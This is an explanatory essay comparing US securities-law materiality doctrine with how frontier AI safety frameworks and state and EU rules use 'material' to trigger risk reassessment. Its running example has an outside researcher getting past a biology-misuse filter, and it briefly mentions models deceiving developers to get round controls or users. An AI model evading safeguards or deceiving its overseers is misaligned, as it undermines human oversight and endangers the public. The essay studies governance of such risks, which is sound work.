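# Securities-law materiality as a guide to "material new information" in AI risk policies

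## Materiality and AI risk policies: the background

In law, information is material if it is important enough to have consequences. US securities law, which governs the sale of shares and other investments, has relied on this concept for decades. A company that misleads investors can generally be held liable only if it misled them about a material fact. Developers of advanced AI models now use the same word, or similar terms, in their safety policies. These policies, and some of the laws that apply to developers, require them to revisit a risk assessment when something material changes, but seldom define the term.

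Suppose a developer tests whether a model that answers biology questions could help a person with basic training make a dangerous pathogen. The model can give some help, so the developer adds a filter that blocks such requests, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model. Four months later, an outside researcher reports a way of phrasing requests that got past the filter in three of fifty attempts. The answers were partial, and she cannot tell whether they would have helped an attacker. The developer's policy requires a new assessment only if new information is "material". One engineer points out that nobody ever called the filter perfect and that no one has repeated the result. Another replies that the case for release depended entirely on the filter. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about what "material" means, and the policy does not define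 it.

### Frameworks, justifications and triggers

The policy in this example is a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon) at which the developer must have stronger protections in place. Nine contain conditions for stopping a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and nine cover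 when and how often the developer will test its models.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management remains voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are turning parts of it into legal requirements. California and New York have passed laws that build on the frameworks. In the European Union, a developer can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, following the Code is optional and does not conclusively prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. But the Act's own duties are binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

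Such a regime centres on a safety justification, the documented argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Under the Code, a developer identifies the severe risks that could stem from the model, estimates how probable and how serious each harm would be, and compares the result with acceptance criteria already written into its framework. It adds a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what the model can do and attackers may get round the safeguards. The developer then sets out the argument in a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Samwald and colleagues also require the Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the argument would stop holding. In the biology example, a careful developer would have listed "someone finds a reliable way round the filter". The two engineers would then have had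 less to disagree about, though they could still have disputed whether three successes in fifty attempts count as reliable.

A reassessment trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to revisit a safety justification. Some triggers are scheduled. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing a Risk Report, its own general assessment, every three to six months. Other triggers depend on the developer's actions. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks without waiting for the next scheduled report. Both kinds are fairly easy to apply, although "significantly" leaves room for argument.

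Information from outside the company is harder to handle. The Code requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release, and suggests doing so through user feedback, payments to people who report flaws, and checks of public forums for signs of misuse. A company that does this properly will receive a great many reports, most of them minor, and cannot repeat its whole assessment for each. The Code therefore sets a threshold for reassessment, which is evidence that has "materially undermined" the justification. The developer must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again, though it may reuse earlier work that still applies. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must add protections and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

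### What US securities law requires

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States takes on duties to the people who might buy them. *Materiality In Review* (Terrell, 2021), a guide from the law firm Bracewell, describes the securities laws as a framework for giving investors enough information to decide intelligently whether to buy or sell securities or approve a business proposal. The law lets investors buy risky shares but forbids misleading them about those shares. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026 with its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose cover states that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

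The best-known prohibition is Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, publishes the current text as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. The rule covers any purchase or sale of a security. Besides outright fraud, it prohibits making untrue statements of a material fact and omitting a material fact when that makes the company's other statements misleading. If the biology developer told investors that its filter prevents misuse, while knowing about the researcher's result, it could be violating the rule. If it had made no statement that the result would make misleading, this part of the rule would not require it to disclose the result, although other provisions do require companies to report on particular subjects.

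Rule 14a-9 applies the same idea to shareholder votes. Most shareholders do not attend meetings and instead authorise someone else to vote for them, which is called giving a proxy. Whoever asks for proxies must not mislead shareholders about a material fact. They also must not omit a fact needed to correct an earlier message on the same meeting or subject if that message has since become false or misleading (the rule is reproduced in PocketLaw's *False or misleading statements*). According to SEC staff guidance on mergers in *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*, a takeover target may fall under the rule merely by promoting the deal in public, because its remarks could sway the votes of the other company's shareholders.

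Both the SEC and private investors can enforce these rules, and lawsuits by both have shaped the meaning of "material". The SEC brought the case against Texas Gulf Sulphur, which had issued a misleading press release about exploratory drilling. The Supreme Court's leading decision, *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), came from a private suit for damages over a merger proxy statement.

The Court reasoned in that decision that if companies were liable for leaving out almost anything, managers would protect themselves by disclosing everything and would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", leaving them worse informed. It therefore chose a stricter test, under which a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC adopted nearly the same words in Rule 405 to limit what a company must supply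 when a form asks for information on a subject. Materiality thus determines which errors can lead to liability and also keeps required disclosures short enough to read. According to Terrell, the SEC came to rely on materiality more heavily in 2020, when it replaced some fixed lists of topics with a duty to disclose whatever is material to the particular company, which left more to each company's judgement.

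Some AI developers now have to apply both bodies of rules. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) after a sale that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If an outside researcher finds a hole in a listed developer's safeguards, the company's lawyers may have to consider whether investors need to be told while its safety staff consider whether to reopen the risk assessment, and the two groups can reach different answers.

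### Telling outsiders and thinking again

The standard for what counts as material can differ between securities law and AI risk policies because in securities law it mostly determines what a company must disclose to outsiders, while in a risk policy it determines when an organisation must reassess its risks.

In a typical disclosure dispute, the company already had the fact, and the argument is over whether an investor would have cared. In the biology example, nobody knows yet what the researcher's result means, and a reassessment is meant to find out. The developer therefore has to judge how important the report is before doing the reassessment that would show its importance. A materiality condition that is read too strictly becomes circular, because the developer reassesses only if the risk has changed but needs a reassessment to know whether it has. The Code softens this by requiring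 only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification no longer holds, so a developer cannot wait for proof.

Materiality also matters more in a policy trigger than in securities law. Under Rule 10b-5, a fact's materiality is never enough for liability, because someone must also have deceived investors, for instance by making a false or misleading statement. In the biology developer's policy, materiality is the only condition for the duty to reassess. If the staff decide that the report is not material, nothing happens, and perhaps nobody outside the company learns that the question came up.

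Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. The Supreme Court worried that a low bar would overwhelm readers with trivia. This matters less for safety staff, who are specialists and can dismiss a weak report in an afternoon, but each full assessment takes testing time, computing power and expert attention away from other safety work. If the bar is too high, a model stays in use because of an argument that is no longer true. A misled investor has lost money and can sue to recover it, while the people whom a misused biology model might injure may never have dealt with the developer.

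Still, the two activities overlap. A company cannot know that an old statement to shareholders has become misleading unless someone looks at it again, so the duty to correct in Rule 14a-9 involves some rethinking. Terrell also stresses that disclosure already requires a lot of forecasting. A company has to estimate the likelihood and effect of future events, then judge whether a hypothetical investor would think them important. A developer reading the researcher's report has a similar task, which is the main reason to expect any help from securities law.

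Reassessment under the Code also ends in a disclosure, since the developer must give the AI Office its updated Model Report within five business days of approving it. But Samwald and colleagues require that update to rest on a new full assessment. A developer that only added a paragraph about the filter to its old report would have made a disclosure without doing the reassessment.

### Importance, audience and authority

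The engineers' quarrel contains three separate questions, and borrowing a definition from securities law might settle one of them while leaving the others open.

One question is what counts as important. The importance of a fact depends on what the reader had already taken into account, and on how likely and how bad the consequences are. If the developer's safety justification was based on the filter almost never failing, three successes in fifty attempts, or 6 per cent, undermines it. The same result changes little if the justification already allowed for one failure in ten attempts.

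Another question is who the information must be important to. A shareholder may reasonably ignore a weakness that won't lose the company any customers, while a biosecurity specialist may be very worried by it. Even a listed company can have to consider people other than its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and, in the words of its prospectus, the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct".

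The last issue is who decides. An exact definition is of limited use if the person applying it has strong reasons to decide that information is not material. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board, whose approval they need only in certain cases. A company that sells shares also makes the first decision about what is material to investors, but it knows that the SEC or a shareholder may later take the matter to court, where a judge or jury can disagree.

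## How AI policies and laws use the word "material"

Like the biology developer's policy, the main published AI policies and laws do not define "material" on its own, but some of their clauses give readers much more help than others. How much a clause helps depends on what the word qualifies, whose belief counts, and whether there are examples. A material change in a model's abilities is easier to recognise than the material undermining of an argument, and a material edit to a policy is different from both. A developer that must act when "we believe" something has more freedom than one that must act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, because an outsider can show that the grounds existed even if the developer drew no conclusion from them. Examples matter because, without a definition, readers must rely mostly on them.

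### The EU Code of Practice

The Code's threshold for reassessment, reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the safety justification, is in Measure 7.6. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds, in which a "provider" is a developer that offers a model in the EU:

1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (such as the tools and computing power it can use) have changed or will change materially.
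3. The model's use, or the way AI systems incorporate it, has changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involve the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the provider's tests (how well the results predict behaviour outside the test), have materially improved testing methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

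The examples about capabilities, uses and testing repeat the word "materially". A provider can learn from them which areas to check, but not how large a change has to be. The examples about listed conditions and about incidents omit the word, which makes them easier to apply.

Read literally, the example about incidents is very broad. The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and its definition of a similar model is wide enough to include other companies' models. On that reading, a near miss at a competitor would give a provider grounds for an update. A parallel list in Measure 1.3 includes incidents and near misses only if they are "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such limit, which weakens a provider's possible argument that the examples are only illustrations and that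 each event must still in fact undermine a justification. Lawyers often treat such a difference as deliberate, although it could also be loose drafting.

The biology developer would have trouble calling the researcher's report a near miss, because nobody was trying to make a pathogen. The report better fits the example about inaccurate assessments. But the developer would then have to decide whether the inaccuracy is material, which is the question the engineers started with.

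The example about listed conditions offers a way to avoid that argument. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to list these conditions, so the provider decides what would count before it has a released product to defend. But the provider also has a reason to keep the list short and vague, since every precise entry commits it to more work later, and Measure 7.2 sets no minimum length or level of detail. Leaving out an obvious condition would still not excuse the provider, because the listed conditions are only one of the five examples.

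Under Measure 7.6, when new evidence makes an update necessary, the provider should finish it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds. If the provider itself is changing the model, for instance by training it further, it must complete the new assessment and the update before making the changed version available. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report. This wording omits "materially", so the six-month requirement seems to apply after even a small change.

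Measure 1.3 applies the phrase "materially undermined" to the provider's whole framework. A provider must assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or the provider's adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined. The measure gives three examples of such grounds. The first is a material change in how the provider develops models, if the provider can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. The second is the example about incidents and near misses. The third is a material change in the risks, for example because a safeguard has become "materially less effective".

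The examples about development methods and incidents come closest to explaining "material", because they treat a change as material if it makes a model's risks unacceptable. Applying that standard to Measure 7.6 would be a mistake, because a provider that waited for signs of unacceptable risk would often reassess too late. The standard also varies within Measure 1.3, since a safeguard can become materially less effective while the overall risk stays acceptable.

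Measure 7.5 uses "material" in a way much closer to securities law. The Model Report must contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether the model brings about "material changes in the systemic risk landscape". This rule governs what to tell an outside reader and does not trigger a reassessment. The examples are evidence of new ways to improve models, designs that materially improve efficiency or capability, techniques that make it materially easier to train a model across computers in different locations, and signs that safeguards are becoming less effective, such as a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. Other developers could adopt most of these techniques, so a discovery may be material under Measure 7.5 even if the risks of the provider's own model remain acceptable.

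### Probability and severity in the Code

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", "near miss" and "including", but not "material". Article 3(2) of the AI Act does define risk, as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. If "materially undermined" meant a large enough change in that combination, the Code would already contain something like securities law's probability-magnitude balancing, in which a court judges an uncertain event by how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

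The text does not go that far. One of the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, says to resolve doubts in the light of probability and severity, but only doubts about Appendix 1. That appendix covers which risks a provider has to consider, along with their characteristics and sources, and does not address when a provider must reopen an assessment. For the Code's measures, the same recital says more generally to interpret them in the light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This favours an update in a doubtful case but provides no way to measure doubt.

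The Code can also be read to reach a similar result indirectly. Its glossary adopts the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3, including "risk". A provider then bases its justification partly on the estimates of probability and severity it makes under Measure 3.4. Evidence that greatly changes either estimate would undermine the justification in any ordinary sense of the word. This is a reasonable inference from the process the Code sets out, but a provider still has to decide how large the change must be.

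### Google's circular definition

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) centres on critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no protections. Google assesses a new model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

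The glossary merges these two conditions, which seem separate because one is about the model and the other is about the argument for its safety. It defines "material capability increases" as new capabilities or "material increases in model performance" that Google believes could "materially undermine" its justifications. Deciding whether a gain is material therefore requires asking whether it could materially undermine the justifications, which is already the other condition. The definition also uses "material" to explain "material", and "materially undermine" has no definition of its own.

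Google also has to decide whether a change is material before it runs the full assessment that would settle the question, so it runs simpler checks first. After a round of further training, staff look at the new version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run short automated tests for dangerous abilities. These checks probably determine most of what counts as "material" at Google in practice, although the framework contains no figure for how large a gain in score counts. The glossary's only example is a version that reaches a critical capability level its predecessor had not reached, which hardly anyone would dispute is material.

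A sympathetic reader could treat "material capability increase" as a label for any gain that meets both conditions. The definition is then clumsy but usable, and its meaning depends entirely on "materially undermine", a phrase the Code also leaves undefined.

Google also uses two standards of belief. For a new version of a model, the test is whether "we believe" the increase could undermine the justification. For an early review of the whole framework, Google must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it, which repeats Measure 1.3 almost word for word. An outsider could therefore argue more easily that Google should have reviewed its framework than that it should have reassessed a particular model. However, the test for a new version is easier to meet in one respect, because the increase need only be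 one that "could" undermine the justification, while a provider applying Measure 7.6 asks whether the justification has already been undermined.

None of this would apply to the researcher's report on the biology model, because the model has not changed. A looser clause covers evidence that arrives after release. Under it, Google "may" update its risk assessments, safety cases (its name for safety justifications that cover severe risks) and protections as a result of monitoring. An internal governance body reviews "material updates" to a safety case, but the framework does not define which updates are material.

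### OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations and is the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to severe risks. It goes beyond legal requirements in places and may define catastrophic risk differently.

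For models under the AI Act, OpenAI follows Measure 7.6 closely. It will update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the basis for considering the risks acceptable. But it gives only three examples to the Code's five, and they are narrower: a material change in capabilities through further training, a change in use or integration that "materially increase[s] risk", and a serious incident. The list omits near misses, incidents at other companies, and advances in testing. The example about use is also harder to satisfy than its counterpart in the Code, because the change must increase risk, whereas the Code requires only a material change in use. These omissions may make no legal difference, since OpenAI presents the list as illustrative and wrote the document to comply with the Code, but they could still influence what staff look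 for.

OpenAI's wording makes it easier to skip the six-month update than the Code does. The Code lets a provider skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", which adds "materially" and leaves out propensities and affordances. If a model became no more capable over six months but more inclined to deceive its users, the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's wording would let the company leave the report as it was.

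OpenAI also describes quick evaluations that avoid some of Google's difficulty. It may run them when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed", and use the results to decide whether to update the report or add protections. "May have" is a low threshold, which suits a quick test. If the biology developer had such a clause, it could repeat the researcher's fifty attempts without first deciding that they undermined anything. However, OpenAI does not commit to these tests, and writes only that it "may from time to time" conduct them.

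Anthropic mostly uses "significantly" rather than "material". Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires an unscheduled analysis of a newly released model only if "we determine" that the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed in public. The policy also requires an analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks that "significantly exceed" those of all the publicly analysed models. These risks are that the model might act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, or might automate AI research.

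The policy does not explain "significantly", but readers can use the models in Anthropic's published analyses as a baseline. "Materially undermined" has a baseline only if the developer has written its justification in enough detail. However, both triggers depend on the company's own determination, and the 30-day period does not begin until the company has made one. Both also apply only to new or newly used models, so a finding about an existing model, like the researcher's, would not require an unscheduled analysis under either.

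None of these triggers contains the phrase "material new information". The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy is "noteworthy new information". If Anthropic starts using a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable in light of any such information. The policy uses the word "material" elsewhere. For example, Anthropic will promptly notify its board of a substantiated breach of the policy that involves a "material safety risk", and a Risk Report must include any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". Anthropic defines "material" in neither of these uses, though it does explain "significantly redacted" by what a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important. It handles legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents, so it may still have a duty like the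 one in Measure 7.6 even though this policy has no such clause.

| Clause | What the word qualifies | Whose belief counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 7.6 | Undermining of the justification for accepting a model's risks | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Five |
| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 1.3 | Undermining of the framework's adequacy or of adherence to it | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Three |
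| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 7.5 | Changes in the risk landscape | No belief standard; the AI Office is the reader | Four |
| Google, new versions of a model | Increase in performance, and undermining of the justification | "We believe" | One |
| Google, early review of the framework | Undermining of the framework's adequacy or of adherence to it | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | None |
| OpenAI, Model Report updates | Undermining of the basis for accepting a model's risks | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Three |
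| Anthropic, unscheduled analyses | Difference in capability or risk ("significantly") | "We determine" | None |

### State laws

The American state laws contain no equivalent of Measure 7.6. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, "any criteria that trigger updates" to it. The developer chooses those criteria but must "comply with" the framework it publishes, so its own wording becomes legally binding. A promise to act when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe something is more demanding than a promise to act when "we believe" it, even though the statute treats both alike.

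The statute uses "material" directly in two duties. One requires a large developer that makes "a material modification to its frontier AI framework" to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Here, "material" describes a change to a document. A developer could rewrite its framework extensively while its models stay the same, or learn something alarming about a model and leave the framework unchanged.

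The other duty prohibits any frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about its compliance with its framework. A statement "that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" is exempt. It must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless statement is not protected.

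This prohibition resembles Rule 10b-5, but the differences in wording could matter. Rule 10b-5 refers to an untrue statement of a material fact, which emphasizes the importance of the fact, while "materially" in the California text qualifies the falsity. A court might treat the two as equivalent, though the statute does not require it to. Rule 10b-5 also concerns purchases and sales of securities, which suggests judging materiality from the investor's point of view. A statement about catastrophic risk on a company's website has no such obvious audience; it could matter to customers, regulators, researchers or the general public. Finally, the California provision has no counterpart to Rule 14a-9's duty to correct an earlier message that has become misleading. If the biology developer truthfully described its filter as effective in March, the provision does not expressly require it to revise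 the description when the researcher writes in July.

The Act's twelve definitions do not include one for "material", but the word appears twice in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition already fixes the size of the harm, so "material risk" presumably means one whose probability is more than negligible. "Materially contribute" means that the model must have played a real part in causing the harm. Neither use concerns whether a fact would interest a reader.

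The statute also uses both "material" and "substantial". A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and its framework must describe how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require one. The statute uses "material" for changes to the framework itself. Nothing in the text indicates whether one word sets a higher bar than the other.

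New York's governor signed an amended act on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The amending bill for the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to publish a "material modification", the same ban on a "materially false or misleading statement", and the same exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It defines sixteen terms but, like California's act, does not define "material". Davis Polk, another law firm, puts the word in quotation marks when it summarises the duty to republish a framework.

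New York added a use of its own by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it whenever there is "a material change to the information reported". The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, along with anything else the state asks for. A new contact person could well be a material change here because officials need to know whom to call, even though it has no effect on the danger from any model. The same word in the same statute can therefore set a very low bar or a fairly high one, depending on the clause's purpose.

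New York also applies an objective standard to critical safety incidents. A developer must report one once it has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, even if the developer has not reached that conclusion itself. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must still work out how large an increase is material. California's reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about what the developer had understood.

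Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's, including "foreseeable and material risk". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law requires developers to publish material modifications with a justification within 30 days. The engrossed version (the text before final passage), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the ban on materially false or misleading statements and the good-faith exception. Its fifteen definitions do not include "material".

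The engrossed text requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must describe and explain any "material deviations" from the law's section on frameworks and recommend improvements. Because that section includes a duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks, an auditor may have to decide whether a developer applied a phrase like "materially undermined" correctly, and then whether any mistake was itself material.

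## The reasonable-investor test

These AI policies and laws do not define "material", but securities law has had a definition since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a takeover case. In February 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son left the board, and five National nominees joined it. In October the board, with those nominees abstaining, approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National and liquidate TSC. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal in a joint proxy statement to the shareholders, who approved it.

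Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued under Rule 14a-9. It argued that the proxy statement had left out these material facts:

- National's president, Stanley Yarmuth, chaired TSC's board, and another National executive chaired its executive committee.
- Both companies had told the SEC that National "may be deemed to be a 'parent'" of TSC.
- The investment bank that judged the terms fair had valued each warrant at about $3.50, although the proxy statement gave a market price of $5.25.
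- National and Madison Fund, a mutual fund with ties to it, had bought large amounts of National's shares. If they had coordinated these purchases, they might have inflated the value of what TSC's shareholders were to receive.

### From "might" to "would"

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled for Northway without a trial on these points. It defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". It took the word "might" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970). The Supreme Court answered that *Mills* had not tried to define materiality.

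*Mills* made the definition of materiality matter more. Under that decision, a shareholder has to prove that a defect in a proxy statement was material and that the vote was an essential step in the deal, but not that the defect changed the result of the vote. Materiality therefore replaces part of the proof of causation that other lawsuits require, and with a low bar a company could owe large damages for a trivial slip. The Court also feared that a low bar would lead companies to disclose too much trivial information, and it agreed with an appeals judge, Henry Friendly, that "might" is "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely".

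The U.S. Supreme Court also saw a danger in setting the standard too high. Nobody can prove afterwards how shareholders would have voted with better information, and management controls what goes into a proxy statement. The Court therefore thought it fair to resolve doubts about a fact's importance in the shareholders' favour. It compromised by replacing the test of whether a reasonable shareholder "might" think a fact important with a substantial likelihood that the shareholder "would" think it important when voting. In 1988 the Court adopted the same standard for Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson*.

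### What each part of the test means

The "substantial likelihood" concerns the investor's reaction, not the event. If a mine has a 10 per cent chance of flooding, the question is how likely a reasonable investor is to consider that 10 per cent chance important. The Court has never put a number on "substantial". Terrell thinks it means more than 50 per cent, because the Court replaced "might" with "would" and in a later case wrote "substantially likely". He accepts that in ordinary English a 35 or 40 per cent chance could also be substantial. A percentage would be hard to apply in any case, because nobody can measure how often a hypothetical investor would consider a fact important.

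The word "reasonable" makes the test objective. Proving that the plaintiff personally cared about a fact, or that the company's managers thought it harmless, is not enough to win. It is less clear how much the reasonable investor knows about finance. Stefan Padfield, a law professor, found that courts have imagined anyone from a sophisticated trader to a naive one. In *Immaterial Lies* (2010), he suggested that the word may only exclude eccentric reasons for investing, such as refusing to own shares in companies with left-handed chief executives.

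A fact can be "important" even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. The plaintiff need only show that it would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. A shareholder could learn that Yarmuth chaired TSC's board, think hard about it, and still vote for the deal. This part of the test suits a reassessment trigger well, because a finding can justify a new look at a model even if the developer ends up keeping it in use.

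The Court then restated the standard as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Terrell reads this as the same test in different words, although the SEC once seemed to treat it as an alternative. The restatement adds a method, comparing the new fact with everything the reader already had. It is still partly circular, since "significantly" may mean little more than "materially". Google's definition of a material capability increase has a similar flaw, but the Court at least identified a reader and a decision, and judges have had fifty years to work out the rest in individual cases.

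### The omissions in the case

The Supreme Court decided that the omitted facts were not so plainly material that Northway could win without a trial, mostly because of what shareholders could already read in the proxy statement. It did not decide that the facts were immaterial.

On control, the proxy statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34 per cent of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10 per cent, and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. It also gave those nominees' jobs at National. A shareholder who knew all this already knew that National had influence over TSC, so learning that two of the nominees held chairmanships might have added little. The Court wrote that omitting the 34 per cent stake and the five nominees would have made the proxy statement materially misleading as a matter of law. The importance of the chairmanships therefore depended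 on what else the proxy statement disclosed.

In the SEC filings, National was described as a company that "may be deemed" a parent of TSC. The lower courts had not settled whether National controlled TSC, so for this purpose the Court had to assume that it did not. Telling shareholders about this description would then have required another sentence denying or doubting that National was a parent, and shareholders might have learned almost nothing from the two together.

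The warrants took more arithmetic. According to the proxy statement, the investment bank had based its favourable opinion partly on a "substantial premium", meaning that National's securities were worth more than the TSC shares they would replace. The size of the premium depended on the prices used:

| Prices used | Premium on TSC preferred | Premium on TSC common |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1969, warrants at $5.25 | 27% | 22% |
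| 7 November 1969, warrants at $3.50 | 12% | 2% |
| 9 October 1969, warrants at $3.50 | 19% | 14% |

The appeals court looked only at the November prices and concluded that the companies had published the good news and left out the bad. TSC and National answered that TSC's shares had risen since October because investors had heard about the deal, so the November prices already contained part of the premium. The Supreme Court could not rule out that explanation. It left for trial whether the proxy statement would have led shareholders to calculate too high a premium, and whether the difference was material.

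The share purchases made up 8.5 per cent of reported trading in National's common stock between its purchase of the TSC stake and the proxy vote. The appeals court thought shareholders should hear about circumstances that suggested manipulation and judge for themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if nobody had manipulated the price, the purchases had no bearing on whether it was reliable. Northway therefore had to show that manipulation had occurred.

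This part of the decision is a poor model for reassessment triggers, because a developer needs to look into suggestive evidence before anyone knows whether the danger is real. But the Court's reasoning was narrower than it first appears. It saw no sign that National had doubted whether there was manipulation. The companies may have been in doubt about control, and there the Court was unwilling to resolve the doubt against disclosing facts "so obviously suggestive of control".

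The Court called materiality a mixed question of law and fact. The law supplies the standard, but someone must still judge what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts and how much those inferences would matter to her. People who agree on what happened can disagree about this, as the engineers at the biology developer do. The Court therefore left the question to whoever decides the facts at trial, often a jury, unless an omission is so obviously important that "reasonable minds cannot differ".

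### Puffery, public facts and opinions

In practice, judges often reject claims before trial under narrower rules about what a reasonable investor would ignore. Padfield calls several of these rules "safety valves" that courts developed to dispose of lawsuits they considered frivolous. Suppose the biology developer has sold shares to the public, knows that the researcher got past its filter in three of fifty attempts, and makes a statement about safety.

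An AI developer might announce, "Our model sets a new standard for responsible science." Courts call such vague optimism puffery and usually treat it as immaterial, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on sales talk. The claim "Our filter blocks every request for help with a pathogen" is different because anyone with access to the model can check it. Padfield objects that the puffery rule protects an executive who knew that the statement was false and meant to deceive. He would prefer judges to dismiss weak suits on other grounds, such as a lack of intent. His objection is stronger when outsiders have little other information. If investors have heard only a vague assurance about a product's safety, that assurance makes up much of the total mix of information on the subject.

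The developer might instead say, "Nobody has ever got past our filter." This is false, but if the main newspapers reported the researcher's result last week, the company can argue that investors already knew the truth and that its statement changed nothing. Lawyers call this defence "truth on the market", and it follows fairly directly from the idea of a total mix. It would be much weaker if the result had appeared only on a specialist forum. A company also cannot always rely on having disclosed the truth itself. Under the "buried facts" doctrine, as Terrell describes it, a company must present information so that a reasonable investor would notice it and grasp its significance. One court added that the more material a fact is, the more prominent it should be. A footnote about filter failures on page 180 might not protect a company that made a false claim on page 1.

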